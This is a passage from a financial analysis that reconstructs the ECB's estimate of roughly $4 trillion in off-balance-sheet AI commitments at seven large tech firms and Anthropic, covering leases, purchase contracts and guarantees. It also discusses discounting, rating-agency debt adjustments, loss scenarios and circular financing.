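|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $1.14 trillion | 36% | $1.0 trillion |
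| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | $2.07 trillion, including guarantees |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | 4% | In the line above |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | 100% (shares are rounded) | $3.07 trillion |

The largest difference is in leases, where the rebuilt amount is about $140 billion higher than the figure read from the chart. The chart figure looks low, because the five hyperscalers' leases alone add up to $1.09 trillion. The Fed may have used older accounts for one of the companies or left out some leases that depend on conditions. Reading the number off a graph could also explain part of the difference.

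The close match on purchase contracts and guarantees, to within about $25 billion, could hide larger differences that cancel out.

Cape Fear Advisors publish a newsletter and are not a regulator or an auditor. They disclose that they use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare their work, so their figures are worth checking against the filings. The three largest amounts they name match the filings. These are Alphabet's purchase contracts, Microsoft's leases that have not yet started and Nvidia's supply commitments, which together make up 41 per cent of the $3.18 trillion total.

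Microsoft's table of contractual obligations shows $443.5 billion of future lease payments in total, and its lease note gives $114.4 billion for leases already running. The difference is $329.1 billion, which confirms that the amount for leases not yet commenced is at face value. The table also shows what falls due by June 2027, which the lease note does not. After subtracting payments on running leases, only about $19 billion of the $329.1 billion is due by then.

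The $51.4 billion of guarantees in the rebuilt total also matches Alphabet's filing. Alphabet (2026) reports $43.8 billion of credit backstops and $7.6 billion of financial guarantees. It records an $815 million liability for the backstops, so a small part of their cost is already on its balance sheet.

Broadcom's $29 billion matches a guarantee that Cape Fear Advisors had described in July in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The guarantee covers part of the debt, about $35 billion, of a vehicle that bought Google's AI chips and leased them to Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI puts the debt at $34.5 billion, with Broadcom supporting $30 billion of it.

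The least certain part of the seven-company total of $3.18 trillion is about $665 billion in purchase contracts, roughly a fifth of the total. This is what remains of the $1.93 trillion in purchase commitments after subtracting those of Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of it presumably belongs to Meta, Oracle and Broadcom. The amount depends on which lines of the accounts Cape Fear Advisors chose to include.

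### Anthropic's commitments at mid-2026

Anthropic made its registration statement, known as an S-1, public on 26 October, about three weeks before the ECB published its estimate. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Anthropic reported two large amounts for 30 June:

- $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, with terms of one to 20 years
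- $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and that will start between 2026 and 2028

Together they come to $587 billion. Six months earlier, the same two lines added up to only $105 billion. The June figures are unaudited.

Global Data Center Hub warns that some measures in the filing overlap, so adding them would count some amounts twice. But these two lines probably overlap very little, because under US rules a company classes each contract, or each part of one, as either a lease or a service.

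A later total suggests that the June lines do not overlap heavily. After 30 June, Anthropic signed or amended agreements that added about $245 billion of minimum obligations, which would raise the total from $587 billion to $832 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion in an amendment on 10 November. If the June lines overlapped heavily, the true June total would be well below $587 billion, and the rise to $900.9 billion would be much harder to explain.

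The remaining $69 billion or so may include leases that have already started, which would be at least partly on Anthropic's balance sheet. The $900.9 billion total could therefore be slightly too high as a count of off-balance-sheet commitments.

Press reports on the October filing give lower totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including leases of computing chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $417 billion of contracts plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments.

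Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025. That date is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only $105 billion on that day.

Anthropic added to the confusion by leaving its total committed spending blank in the October version of its filing.

### Anthropic's suppliers and terms

Anthropic lists minimum payments of $276.2 billion to its three main cloud suppliers in an amended version of its IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity.

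Some of these agreements were in place well before mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported in early June that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud service in November 2025 and reached an agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPUs in April 2026.

| Supplier or arrangement | Amount | Terms | In place by mid-2026? |
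|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum payment | At least partly, with a TPU agreement in April 2026 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum payment | Mostly, with more than $100 billion by early June |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum payment | At least $30 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Partly, with deals from May to October 2026 |
| Lambda, a cloud company | Reportedly $35 billion | Capacity at a Texas data centre | No |
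| Leases under Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years | Probably not |

The rows do not add up to a meaningful total, because they mix minimum amounts with a maximum and a figure that leaves out interest.

The SpaceX and Anthropic Direct amounts come from Forlini. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated data centres. Forlini dates these agreements from around 30 September. Some may be older, given the mistake over the $417 billion.

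The amount for Lambda has the weakest sourcing in the table. It comes from Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal Shows Just How Expensive the AI Race*, which relies on other press reports. Kahn confirms that Anthropic has deals with both Lambda and the cloud company Nscale, but gives no amount for either.

Only a small part of an agreement's total value may be binding. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That comes to $45 billion over three years. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment at any time is about $3.75 billion.

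Later agreements with SpaceX appear firmer. Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Subtracting the $276.2 billion for the first three leaves about $114 billion for SpaceX, if the amounts did not change between versions of the filing.

Anthropic's longest contracts are for power and buildings. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise each year and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. The minimum amounts in the filing therefore understate the contracts' likely cost. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre operator's contract to buy power.

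Anthropic expects to incur about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

### The eight companies by category

The table combines the seven-company figures with Anthropic's. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Date of accounts | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase commitments | Guarantees |
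|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 30 June 2026 | 85.2 | 707.0 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 30 June 2026 | 329.1 | 194.1 | None counted |
| Amazon | 30 June 2026 (purchases: 31 December 2025) | 137.2 | 84.8 | None counted |
| Meta | 30 June 2026 | 279.0 | In the remainder | 28 |
| Oracle | 31 May 2026 | 260 | In the remainder | 3.3 |
| Nvidia | 26 July 2026 | In the remainder | 279 | 3.5 |
| Broadcom | Around the start of August 2026 | In the remainder | In the remainder | 29 |
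| Remainder (inferred) | As above | About 50 | About 665 | None |
| Seven companies | | 1,140 | 1,930 | 115 |
| Anthropic | 30 June 2026 (guarantee: October filing) | 321.4 | 265.6 | 0.5 |
| **Eight companies** | | **1,461** | **2,196** | **116** |
| **Share of total** | | **39%** | **58%** | **3%** |

The remainder is each category's total minus the amounts listed for individual companies. Most of the remainder for leases is probably Nvidia's. The company had signed $74 billion of data centre leases in its own name by November, according to *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

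Anthropic accounts for about 16 per cent of the eight-company total. Its $587 billion in commitments is more than Microsoft's $523 billion, although Microsoft is a far larger business. Anthropic also raises the share of leases in the total, because more than half of its commitments are leases.

The total counts some spending at more than one company. For example, Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee backs a loan that Anthropic's lease payments will repay.

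### What could take the sum past $4 trillion

The eight-company total of $3.77 trillion is about $230 billion short of $4 trillion. Several reasonable changes would close most or all of that gap.

| Version of the sum | Total |
|---|---|
| Fed's chart, plus Anthropic at 30 June | $3.66 trillion |
| Rebuilt total, plus Anthropic at 30 June | $3.77 trillion |
| The same, with Alphabet's wider measures | $3.92 trillion |
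| Fed's chart, plus Anthropic's November total | $3.97 trillion |
| Rebuilt total, plus Anthropic at 30 June and its later contracts | $4.01 trillion |
| Rebuilt total, plus Anthropic's November total | $4.08 trillion |

The simplest explanation is that the ECB included contracts Anthropic signed after June. They were in the same document as the June figures and are large enough to close the gap on their own. But the ECB dates its estimate to the second quarter, which counts against this explanation. The contracts also exceed the gap by only about $10 billion, and the category totals used to calculate that margin are rounded to the nearest $10 billion.

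A wider definition of commitments could have a similar effect, even without any later contracts. It could add the most at Alphabet, whose broader total for purchase commitments includes $104 billion, mainly open orders, that Cape Fear Advisors left out. Alphabet also has a short-term lease of $5.8 billion, plans for another $24.1 billion of backstops, and a promise to provide up to $20 billion to a private company if it meets certain targets. That company is probably Anthropic, since Forlini reports that Google could provide Anthropic with $20 billion.

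These items total $154 billion, slightly short of the amount needed. They are also less certain than most of the amounts in the table. Alphabet has not yet agreed final terms for the additional backstops, and it may never have to provide the $20 billion.

Commitments at Microsoft and Nvidia could account for the rest. Microsoft has $34.6 billion of construction commitments. Nvidia has $65 billion of contracts for cloud capacity and $25 billion of commitments to invest in other companies. Adding these to Alphabet's items would bring the total to about $4.05 trillion. However, Cape Fear Advisors may already have counted the construction and cloud contracts as purchases, in which case adding them again would overstate the total.

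The total depends as much on which quarter's accounts are used as on which categories are counted. Microsoft added $132.5 billion of leases between April and June, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*. For Nvidia, the table uses accounts to 26 July, the closest to the end of June. If the ECB used the previous quarter's accounts instead, Nvidia's supply commitments would be $119 billion rather than $279 billion, and the eight-company total would fall to about $3.61 trillion.

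Accounts from the autumn would raise the total. Nvidia's supply commitments had grown by another $111 billion by November, and its guarantee in Ohio added as much as $105 billion. Those two changes alone would take the eight-company total to about $3.99 trillion. Given the date of the ECB's estimate, its economists are unlikely to have used such recent accounts for companies that publish every quarter.

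There is strong evidence that these three categories make up most of the ECB's total. Nearly all the companies report large purchase contracts and leases, and no other kind of commitment in the filings is nearly as large. It is much less clear how the ECB got from roughly $3.8 trillion to more than $4 trillion. Including later Anthropic contracts or using wider definitions can each bring the total just above $4 trillion, so matching the ECB's figure in one of these ways does not prove that the ECB used it.

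The ECB's exact total is also unknown. If it were $4.1 trillion, Anthropic's November figure would almost be enough to explain it. If it were $4.5 trillion, the ECB would have had to count several hundred billion dollars more at the other seven companies than Cape Fear Advisors did.

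## Why the total cannot be compared directly with debt

A bond appears on a balance sheet at roughly the amount borrowed, without the interest due in later years. The ECB's $4 trillion total counts every future payment in full, including the interest built into rents. This and other differences make the total look too large beside debt, though some of its omissions make it look too small.

### Payments spread over many years

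At mid-2026, the seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count had about $1.14 trillion of leases that had not yet started and $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts, or $3.07 trillion together. Most of the companies publish only part of their payment schedules, so the calculation below is an illustration. It uses an interest rate of 5.5 per cent and equal annual payments starting a year from now, with fifteen payments for the leases and four for the purchases.

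- Leases: $1.14 trillion over fifteen years is $76 billion a year. Fifteen annual payments of $1 are worth $10.04 today, so the leases are worth about $763 billion.
- Purchases: $1.93 trillion over four years is $482.5 billion a year. Four annual payments of $1 are worth $3.51 today, so the purchases are worth about $1.69 trillion.

The total falls by a fifth, to about $2.45 trillion. The leases lose a third of their face value and the purchases lose only 12 per cent, because the companies pay for the purchases much sooner.

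| Change in the assumptions | Present value |
|---|---|
| None | $2.45 trillion |
| Interest rate of 4.5 per cent | $2.55 trillion |
| Interest rate of 7 per cent | $2.33 trillion |
| Purchases paid over two years | $2.54 trillion |
| Purchases paid over eight years | $2.29 trillion |
| Lease payments start two years later | $2.38 trillion |
| 7 per cent, purchases over eight years and lease payments two years later | $2.05 trillion |

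Even the lowest result is more than two and a half times the seven companies' debt of roughly $800 billion, so timing explains only a modest part of the gap between commitments and debt.

Another way to make the two comparable is to add future interest to the debt. If the companies owed $800 billion for another ten years at 5.5 per cent, they would pay $440 billion in interest, for a total of $1.24 trillion. The undiscounted commitments would then be about two and a half times the debt, compared with nearly four times without the interest.

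Discounting matters most for the longest contracts. The newsletter ARPU cites a Google power contract that runs for 28 years. At a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, equal payments over that period are worth about half their face value today, whereas an order for chips due next quarter is worth nearly its full face value.

Including Anthropic raises the total for leases and purchases to $3.66 trillion at face value and about $2.9 trillion after discounting. The discounted figure assumes that Anthropic's purchase payments are spread over four years, which is too short for many of its contracts, as they run for up to twenty years. Spreading the payments over ten years would lower the discounted total by only about $30 billion.

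### Promises the companies have made to each other

A simple sum also includes the companies' commitments to each other. If an AI company commits $100 billion to a cloud provider, the cloud provider commits $50 billion to a chip designer, and the chip designer commits $25 billion to a manufacturer outside the group, the sum is $175 billion, but the three companies together owe only $25 billion to anyone outside the group. Outside investors hold nearly all of the technology companies' bonds, so the $25 billion is the better figure to compare with the group's debt.

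The $175 billion is more useful for tracing how one company's failure would affect the others. If the AI company could not pay, the cloud provider would lose $100 billion of expected revenue and still owe the chip designer $50 billion.

The ECB has not confirmed whether it subtracted promises of this kind, but it probably did not. Lichtenberg mentions no such deduction in his account of its method, and the size of the total also suggests a plain sum. Before any deduction, the leases, purchases and guarantees in the eight companies' filings come to about $3.77 trillion. That is already below the ECB's figure, and a deduction would widen the gap.

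Anthropic's contracts give some idea of the overlap. By November, Anthropic had promised at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, about 7 per cent of $4 trillion. It signed some of those contracts after June, so they created less overlap on the date the ECB used. The hyperscalers' orders from Nvidia and Broadcom would add to the overlap, but the hyperscalers do not publish a breakdown by supplier.

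Subtracting the commitments that companies in the group make to each other would still leave some double counting. A hyperscaler might order $10 billion of servers from a manufacturer outside the group, which then orders $7 billion of chips from Nvidia. Nvidia then orders $2 billion of memory. The hyperscaler and Nvidia have committed $12 billion to companies outside the group, so none of it would be subtracted, even though $7 billion of the hyperscaler's spending will go to Nvidia.

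The ECB warns of the same problem in the companies' sales. When chipmakers finance their customers, it says, the deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider", as quoted by Lichtenberg. A simple sum of commitments also includes those deals.

### Contracts that have little to do with AI

Some of the $4 trillion will pay for films, warehouses, ordinary cloud storage and other things the companies would need even without AI. None of the companies reports how much.

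The table gives a rough range by applying low and high percentages to the $3.77 trillion found in the filings. The percentages are guesses, guided by the companies' descriptions of their contracts. Amazon gets the widest range because it also leases warehouses, offices and aircraft.

| Commitments | Amount | Unrelated to AI, low assumption | Unrelated to AI, high assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's leases and purchases | $222 billion | 25%, or $56 billion | 100%, or $222 billion |
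| Alphabet's purchases | $707 billion | 5%, or $35 billion | 20%, or $141 billion |
| Microsoft's leases and purchases | $523 billion | 2%, or $10 billion | 10%, or $52 billion |
| Everything else | $2,321 billion | None | 5%, or $116 billion |
| Total | $3,773 billion | 3%, or $101 billion | 14%, or $532 billion |

On these assumptions, at least 86 per cent of the total relates to AI. The result depends heavily on treating nearly all data centre contracts as AI contracts, but a hyperscaler can use the same building to train AI models and to store customers' email, and it can change the mix after signing the lease. If a fifth of the capacity went to ordinary cloud services, the share unrelated to AI would be well above 14 per cent.

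Whether the contracts are for AI matters for a headline about "AI commitments", but much less for a comparison with the companies' debt. Alphabet's bonds also fund things other than AI, so comparing all of its commitments with all of its debt is consistent in this respect. Comparing the full $4 trillion with the Fed's estimate of $1.1 trillion in public debt tied to advanced computing would be inconsistent, because only the Fed tried to exclude other spending.

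### What the buyer gets in return

Unlike a borrower, which has already received the money it must repay, a company with a purchase commitment has not yet received the goods or services it will pay for.

Suppose Firm B and Firm D each have to pay $3 billion next March. Firm D borrowed the money two years ago and spent it on servers that are now worth $1.5 billion. Firm B has ordered new servers for $3 billion. Firm D gets nothing new when it pays, but Firm B gets the servers. If server prices have fallen by 40 per cent by then, Firm B's servers are worth $1.8 billion, so it has lost $1.2 billion rather than the full $3 billion. If the manufacturer fails to deliver, Firm B normally owes nothing.

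This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Firm D also received something for its money, and its old servers are still among its assets. Both companies must pay $3 billion in cash next March, and both may end up with equipment that earns less than it cost.

The ECB nevertheless calls such commitments "debt-like", because other companies have borrowed against them. The Federal Reserve similarly writes, in a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that the companies' exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities".

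The ECB's argument is weaker for equipment due within a year, such as most of what Microsoft has ordered. That spending is more like next year's investment budget than a long-term loan.

Leases that have not yet commenced are the commitments most like debt. For the eight companies, they total $1.46 trillion at face value, or about $980 billion in present value on the assumptions used above. Long-term power and computing contracts would add to the debt-like part, but the filings do not give enough detail to estimate how much.

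Lichtenberg also reports the ECB's view that, if earnings disappoint, the debt behind the AI buildout "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets". For an ordinary lease, however, the tenant records the liability when the building opens, whether its earnings are good or bad, though weak earnings would make the liability harder to carry. The ECB's description fits guarantees better, because a guarantor may have to record a loss when the company it supports gets into trouble.

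### What the total may leave out

Renewals may be the largest omission, because the notes usually include only the first term of a lease that the tenant can extend. Yet the tenant may have little choice but to renew. By the end of the first term, it has connected its servers to its network and is running customers' work on them. Finding another site with enough electricity could take years, and leaving might also trigger a payment under a guarantee to the landlord.

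Suppose a tenth of the seven companies' $1.14 trillion of unstarted leases, or $114 billion, had a first term of four years, and the tenants then stayed for another sixteen at the same rent. They would pay a further $456 billion that the total leaves out, worth about $240 billion today when discounted at 5.5 per cent a year. The share of such leases is unknown, and the total may already include part of this amount as guarantees that landlords receive in return for the short terms.

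The total also excludes the debts of special-purpose vehicles that the companies do not consolidate, although it usually includes the rent that will repay those debts. If the tenant is not one of the eight companies, the total excludes the rent as well.

Some other estimates try to cover more of this financing. The data firm MacroMicro puts big tech's "off-balance-sheet commitments and financing exposure" at more than $3.5 trillion. That description sounds broader than the ECB's, but the stated minimum is lower than the ECB's $4 trillion, perhaps because MacroMicro counted fewer companies or used earlier accounts.

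Deals signed after the count are easier to measure:

| Later change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after June | About $245 billion |
| Growth in Nvidia's supply commitments between July and November | $111 billion |
| Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio | Up to $105 billion |
| Leases that Meta signed in July | About $68 billion |
| Total | About $530 billion |

Without the Anthropic agreements, which the ECB may already have included, the changes add up to about $284 billion. The companies will also have paid off some older commitments since June, so the total will have grown by less than the value of the new contracts.

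The Ohio campus that Nvidia's guarantee supports shows how much can lie outside the sample. Cape Fear Advisors list six parties to the project, and Nvidia is the only one among the Fed's seven companies. The count for those seven leaves out OpenAI's rent, the developer SB Energy's spending on construction and the cost of the power plants. SB Energy says it has no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding the plants, so at least part of that cost has no confirmed payer yet.

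OpenAI is probably the most important company missing from the estimate, because it rents computing power on a scale similar to Anthropic's. Including it would increase both the total and the overlap, since it buys capacity from several of the eight companies.

### How rating agencies adjust debt

Rating agencies have to judge whether a company can repay its lenders, so they cannot ignore its leases and guarantees. They calculate adjusted debt, which is reported borrowing plus only those other commitments that they think work like borrowing.

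Leases already running are the easiest to add to debt, because the company has recorded them at present value. A rating agency can include the liability for a lease that has not started in its forecast for the year the building opens, as S&P does for Oracle. Agencies generally treat ordinary equipment orders as future spending, which reduces the cash they expect the company to have but does not count as debt.

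Guarantees require more judgement. An agency may add nothing if the company being supported could easily pay its own bills, but it can add the full amount if that company would probably fail without help.

Suppose Firm B has borrowed $20 billion and earns $10 billion a year before interest, tax, rent and depreciation. It has also signed the fifteen-year data centre lease from the earlier example.

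| Obligation | Amount added | Adjusted debt so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reported borrowing | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Leases already running | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Data centre lease, $15 billion at face value | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| Guarantee for a weak supplier | $2 billion | $37 billion |
| Server order, $3 billion | None | $37 billion |

Adjusted debt is 3.7 times Firm B's annual earnings, compared with 2.0 times for reported borrowing alone. But the 3.7 includes the debt from the new data centre and none of the income. If the data centre brings in another $2.5 billion a year, the ratio falls to about 3.0. Agencies therefore prefer to add the lease in a forecast, where they can also include the data centre's expected income, although the forecast may be too optimistic about customers.

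A similar calculation for the Fed's seven companies starts with about $800 billion of debt. Adding $763 billion for the present value of unstarted leases and $115 billion for guarantees gives about $1.7 trillion. If the $800 billion excludes leases that have already started, adding the five hyperscalers' recorded leases would bring the total to almost $2.0 trillion. Adjusted debt would therefore be at least twice the reported amount, but well below the $3.18 trillion of commitments in the companies' filings. An agency that expected most of the guaranteed companies to meet their own obligations would get a lower figure.

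Including off-balance-sheet obligations affects some companies much more than others. In August an investment commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) added these obligations to each hyperscaler's debt and compared the result with shareholders' equity. Meta's ratio rose from 0.36 to 2.08, and Oracle's was higher still. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were all at around 1.0. The average for large US companies has recently been between 0.75 and 0.95, but it excludes off-balance-sheet obligations, so the hyperscalers look worse against it than they would in a like-for-like comparison.

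If the commentary added Meta's obligations at face value, discounting them would also lower the company's ratio. A reduction of a fifth, as in the seven-company illustration, would bring it to about 1.74, still almost five times the ratio based on reported debt.

Advisor Perspectives nevertheless says these obligations do not change its view of the companies' credit. It argues that bond prices and the cost of insuring against default already reflect everything in the filings, including the commitments in the notes. This is a reasonable argument that the commitments are not secret, but it is less convincing as evidence that they are safe, because investors can read a disclosure and still misjudge the risk.

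In an August blog post, the ECB noted that hyperscalers often have credit ratings of AA- or higher, while most euro area corporate bond issuers are rated A or BBB. It warned that hyperscalers' high ratings may depend on assumptions about revenue growth and leverage that turn out to be wrong.

By November, bond investors were demanding more interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same ratings, especially on longer-term bonds. According to Colliander, the ECB thinks this may mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. Investors may also want a higher return for buying more hyperscaler debt after taking on so much in one year, even if they agree with the rating agencies about the risk of default.

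## How the commitments could lead to losses, and for whom

The ECB's adverse case begins with AI companies earning less than investors expect. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB thinks concerns about financing or competition from cheaper AI models could undermine those expectations. A company whose AI business disappoints can stop signing new contracts, but it still has to honour existing ones.

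### If AI earns less than planned

Suppose this happens to Firm B, which has $25 billion of borrowing and leases that have already started, and earns $10 billion a year before interest, tax, rent and depreciation. It borrows to pay for its $3 billion of servers when they arrive, and records a lease liability of about $10 billion when its data centre opens.

| | Borrowing and leases | Annual earnings | Ratio |
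|---|---|---|---|
| Before the servers arrive and the data centre opens | $25 billion | $10 billion | 2.5 |
| Afterwards, if AI earns what Firm B planned | $38 billion | $12.5 billion | 3.0 |
| Afterwards, if AI disappoints | $38 billion | $9 billion | 4.2 |

In the last row, the new data centre earns $1 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion, and the rest of the business earns $8 billion instead of $10 billion. The $1 billion covers the rent on the building but leaves nothing to pay for the servers. Firm B owes the same amount in both later rows, so the rise from 3.0 to 4.2 comes entirely from lower earnings. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB describes this worsening in leverage and credit ratings.

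Firm B's shareholders lose first, as their shares fall. Firm B may also have to write down the servers and its right to use the building. Its bondholders lose next, even if Firm B never misses a payment. If investors start to demand 6.5 per cent on a 20-year bond that pays 5.5 per cent, the bond's price falls by about 11 per cent. An insurer that holds the bond to maturity still gets all its money back, but a fund that has to sell takes the loss.

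The developer's lenders may lose nothing, because they rely on Firm B's rent and Firm B can still pay it. They are at risk only if Firm B gets into enough trouble to default or to persuade its landlord to accept less rent.

The liabilities would reach the balance sheets slowly, because some of Meta's leases do not start until 2036. Share and bond prices would move much sooner. The ECB warns that a change in what investors believe about AI "could trigger an abrupt market repricing", according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

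A downturn would also hurt suppliers such as Nvidia early. If customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still be committed to large purchases from its own suppliers and would have to record expected losses on the parts before they arrived.

### If a weaker tenant or developer fails

Losses could also start at a much smaller company. Suppose a young cloud company rents a data centre for ten years at $200 million a year, and Firm C, the chip designer, has guaranteed the full $2 billion. The cloud company fails after three years, with $1.4 billion of rent still to pay. Firm C has to cover whatever the landlord cannot recover from a new tenant.

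| What the landlord finds | Rent from the new tenant | Firm C pays |
|---|---|---|
| A new tenant at once, at the old rent | $1.4 billion | Nothing |
| A new tenant after a year, at $120 million a year | $720 million | $680 million |
| No new tenant | Nothing | $1.4 billion |

Firm C recorded a liability of $40 million when it signed the guarantee. In the middle row, it would have to recognise most of a $680 million loss at about the time the cloud company failed, although it would pay it over seven years. Losses on this path therefore come more suddenly than the lease liabilities in the ECB's adverse case.

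The landlord collects $1.4 billion in every row, so its lenders are safe as long as Firm C can pay. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve thinks large technology companies may absorb weaker firms' losses in this way. That is worse for the large companies' shareholders but may be better for the financial system, since a very profitable company can usually bear a loss more easily than an indebted investment fund.

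Chip makers also support loans to buy chips. 樊, drawing on the Fed's account, reports that they often guarantee the future value of the chips offered as collateral. For example, if a lender seizes chips guaranteed at $600 million and can sell them for only $350 million, the chip maker pays the other $250 million. It would probably face several such claims at once, because second-hand prices fall furthest when many customers fail together. The cheap used chips would also compete with its new ones.

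A guarantee of rent may not protect investors and lenders if the developer fails before the building is finished. Suppose Firm B's developer has spent $6 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from its investors and $4.4 billion from lenders, and the unfinished site sells for $3.5 billion. The investors lose everything and the lenders lose $0.9 billion. Firm B normally owes no rent on a building it never received, so its strong credit does not protect either group. If Firm B has promised customers the building's computing power, it must find that capacity elsewhere or fail to deliver it.

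### Who holds the debt

Banks, bond investors and private credit funds lend against the technology companies' commitments. Investors other than banks hold most of the riskier debt. Citing the Fed's report, Lichtenberg lists them as high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (US investment funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized businesses) and other private debt vehicles.

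| Holder | How it is exposed | What could turn a fall in value into a wider problem |
|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | Loans and other exposures to technology firms, developers, vehicles, private credit and utilities | Several kinds of borrower may weaken together |
| High-yield bond funds | Riskier bonds | Investors withdraw money and the fund has to sell |
| Life insurers | Long-term bonds and private loans | Losses reduce the capital that backs their policies |
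| Business development companies and private credit funds | Loans to developers and special-purpose vehicles | Investors want their money back, or the fund's own lenders do |
| Euro area investors | Bonds that US technology companies sell in euros | Prices fall at the same time as those of US technology shares |

The Fed estimates that the parent companies of the largest US banks have "close to $1 trillion" of exposure to large technology firms, data centre developers, special-purpose vehicles for advanced computing, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in the financing. This total combines loans to very safe borrowers, such as Microsoft, with loans to much riskier ones, such as a vehicle with one half-built data centre.

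The $1 trillion is the amount banks have at risk, and their losses would be much smaller. If borrowers behind a tenth of it defaulted and the banks recovered 60 cents on the dollar, the banks would lose $40 billion. The Fed describes the banking system as sound and resilient, and tests large banks' exposures in its annual stress test. But part of the $1 trillion is lending to private credit vehicles, so banks could lose money if loans they did not make go bad. Adding the private credit funds' AI loans to the banks' $1 trillion would count some of the same money twice.

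Some of these funds were already under pressure before any AI downturn. According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, business development companies' prices had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than arriving. Limits on withdrawals protect a fund from having to sell loans cheaply, but an investor who needs cash may then have to sell something else, which can spread the pressure to markets unrelated to data centres.

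Euro area banks have less at stake. In the Review's foreword, the ECB says that a correction in AI-related assets would have no material direct effect on them, but that losses could reach them through their "strong links with non-banks". They have plenty of capital and cash to absorb shocks. Some non-banks are more vulnerable, and the rules that protect the financial system from trouble at these firms are less developed, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

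European investors have taken on more of this debt because US technology companies now sell bonds in euros. Lagarde told members of the European Parliament that investors had absorbed these bonds smoothly, and that the sales had raised the companies' own borrowing costs but had not significantly affected government bond yields. She expects AI-related bond sales to grow substantially and to come from a wider range of companies, so future buyers may be lending to firms with weaker credit than Alphabet's.

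### Circular financing

A guarantee spreads risk best when the guarantor's own business would survive whatever ruined the company it guarantees. In circular financing, where a supplier funds or guarantees its own customer, the same event can hurt both.

The ECB describes chip makers that finance cloud providers and AI developers, which use the money to buy or lease chips. Suppose Firm C invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it on computing power from a cloud company, which spends $7 billion on Firm C's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and Firm C reports $7 billion, but all the money came from Firm C, and nobody outside the three companies has bought anything.

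The developer may attract millions of paying users, in which case Firm C's investment created a real customer. But the developer may also have bought more computing power than it would have with an independent investor's money. Firm C's sales look the same either way. The ECB says demand in such deals is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions", so an analyst who projects Firm C's sales is partly projecting its willingness to keep investing.

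Investing in their own customers affects tech firms' profits as well as their sales. Lichtenberg describes a footnote in which the ECB traces "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon to gains on their stakes in Anthropic. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic. If investors valued Anthropic less highly, Alphabet and Amazon could lose those gains just as the two companies began to doubt Anthropic's future payments. In the same footnote, the ECB also mentions Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave.

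For Firm C, the failure of one customer could bring several losses:

- its investment in the customer, which may become worthless
- future chip sales to that customer
- payments under any guarantee of the customer's rent or debt
- lower prices for its other chips, if the customer's used ones come onto the market

Failures could coincide for the same reason. If Firm C's profits fell, it might stop financing other customers, including some that needed its money to buy their next chips. Those customers would order less from cloud companies, which would need fewer chips. The weakest companies could run out of money within months, well before most of the long leases had started.

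Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, tried to measure how common these links are. They found 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms between 2021 and 2025. They called a relationship circular if the investor and the company it invested in also traded with each other at any point in those years. In 64 per cent of circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it had invested in.

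Circular deals made up 16.1 per cent of the investments between AI firms by number but 46.4 per cent by value, so the practice is concentrated in very large deals. The share by value probably overstates how much money circulates. If ten investors together put $10 billion into an AI developer and only one of them sells it anything, the full $10 billion counts as circular. But the data end in 2025, before commitments jumped in 2026, and exclude guarantees and leases.

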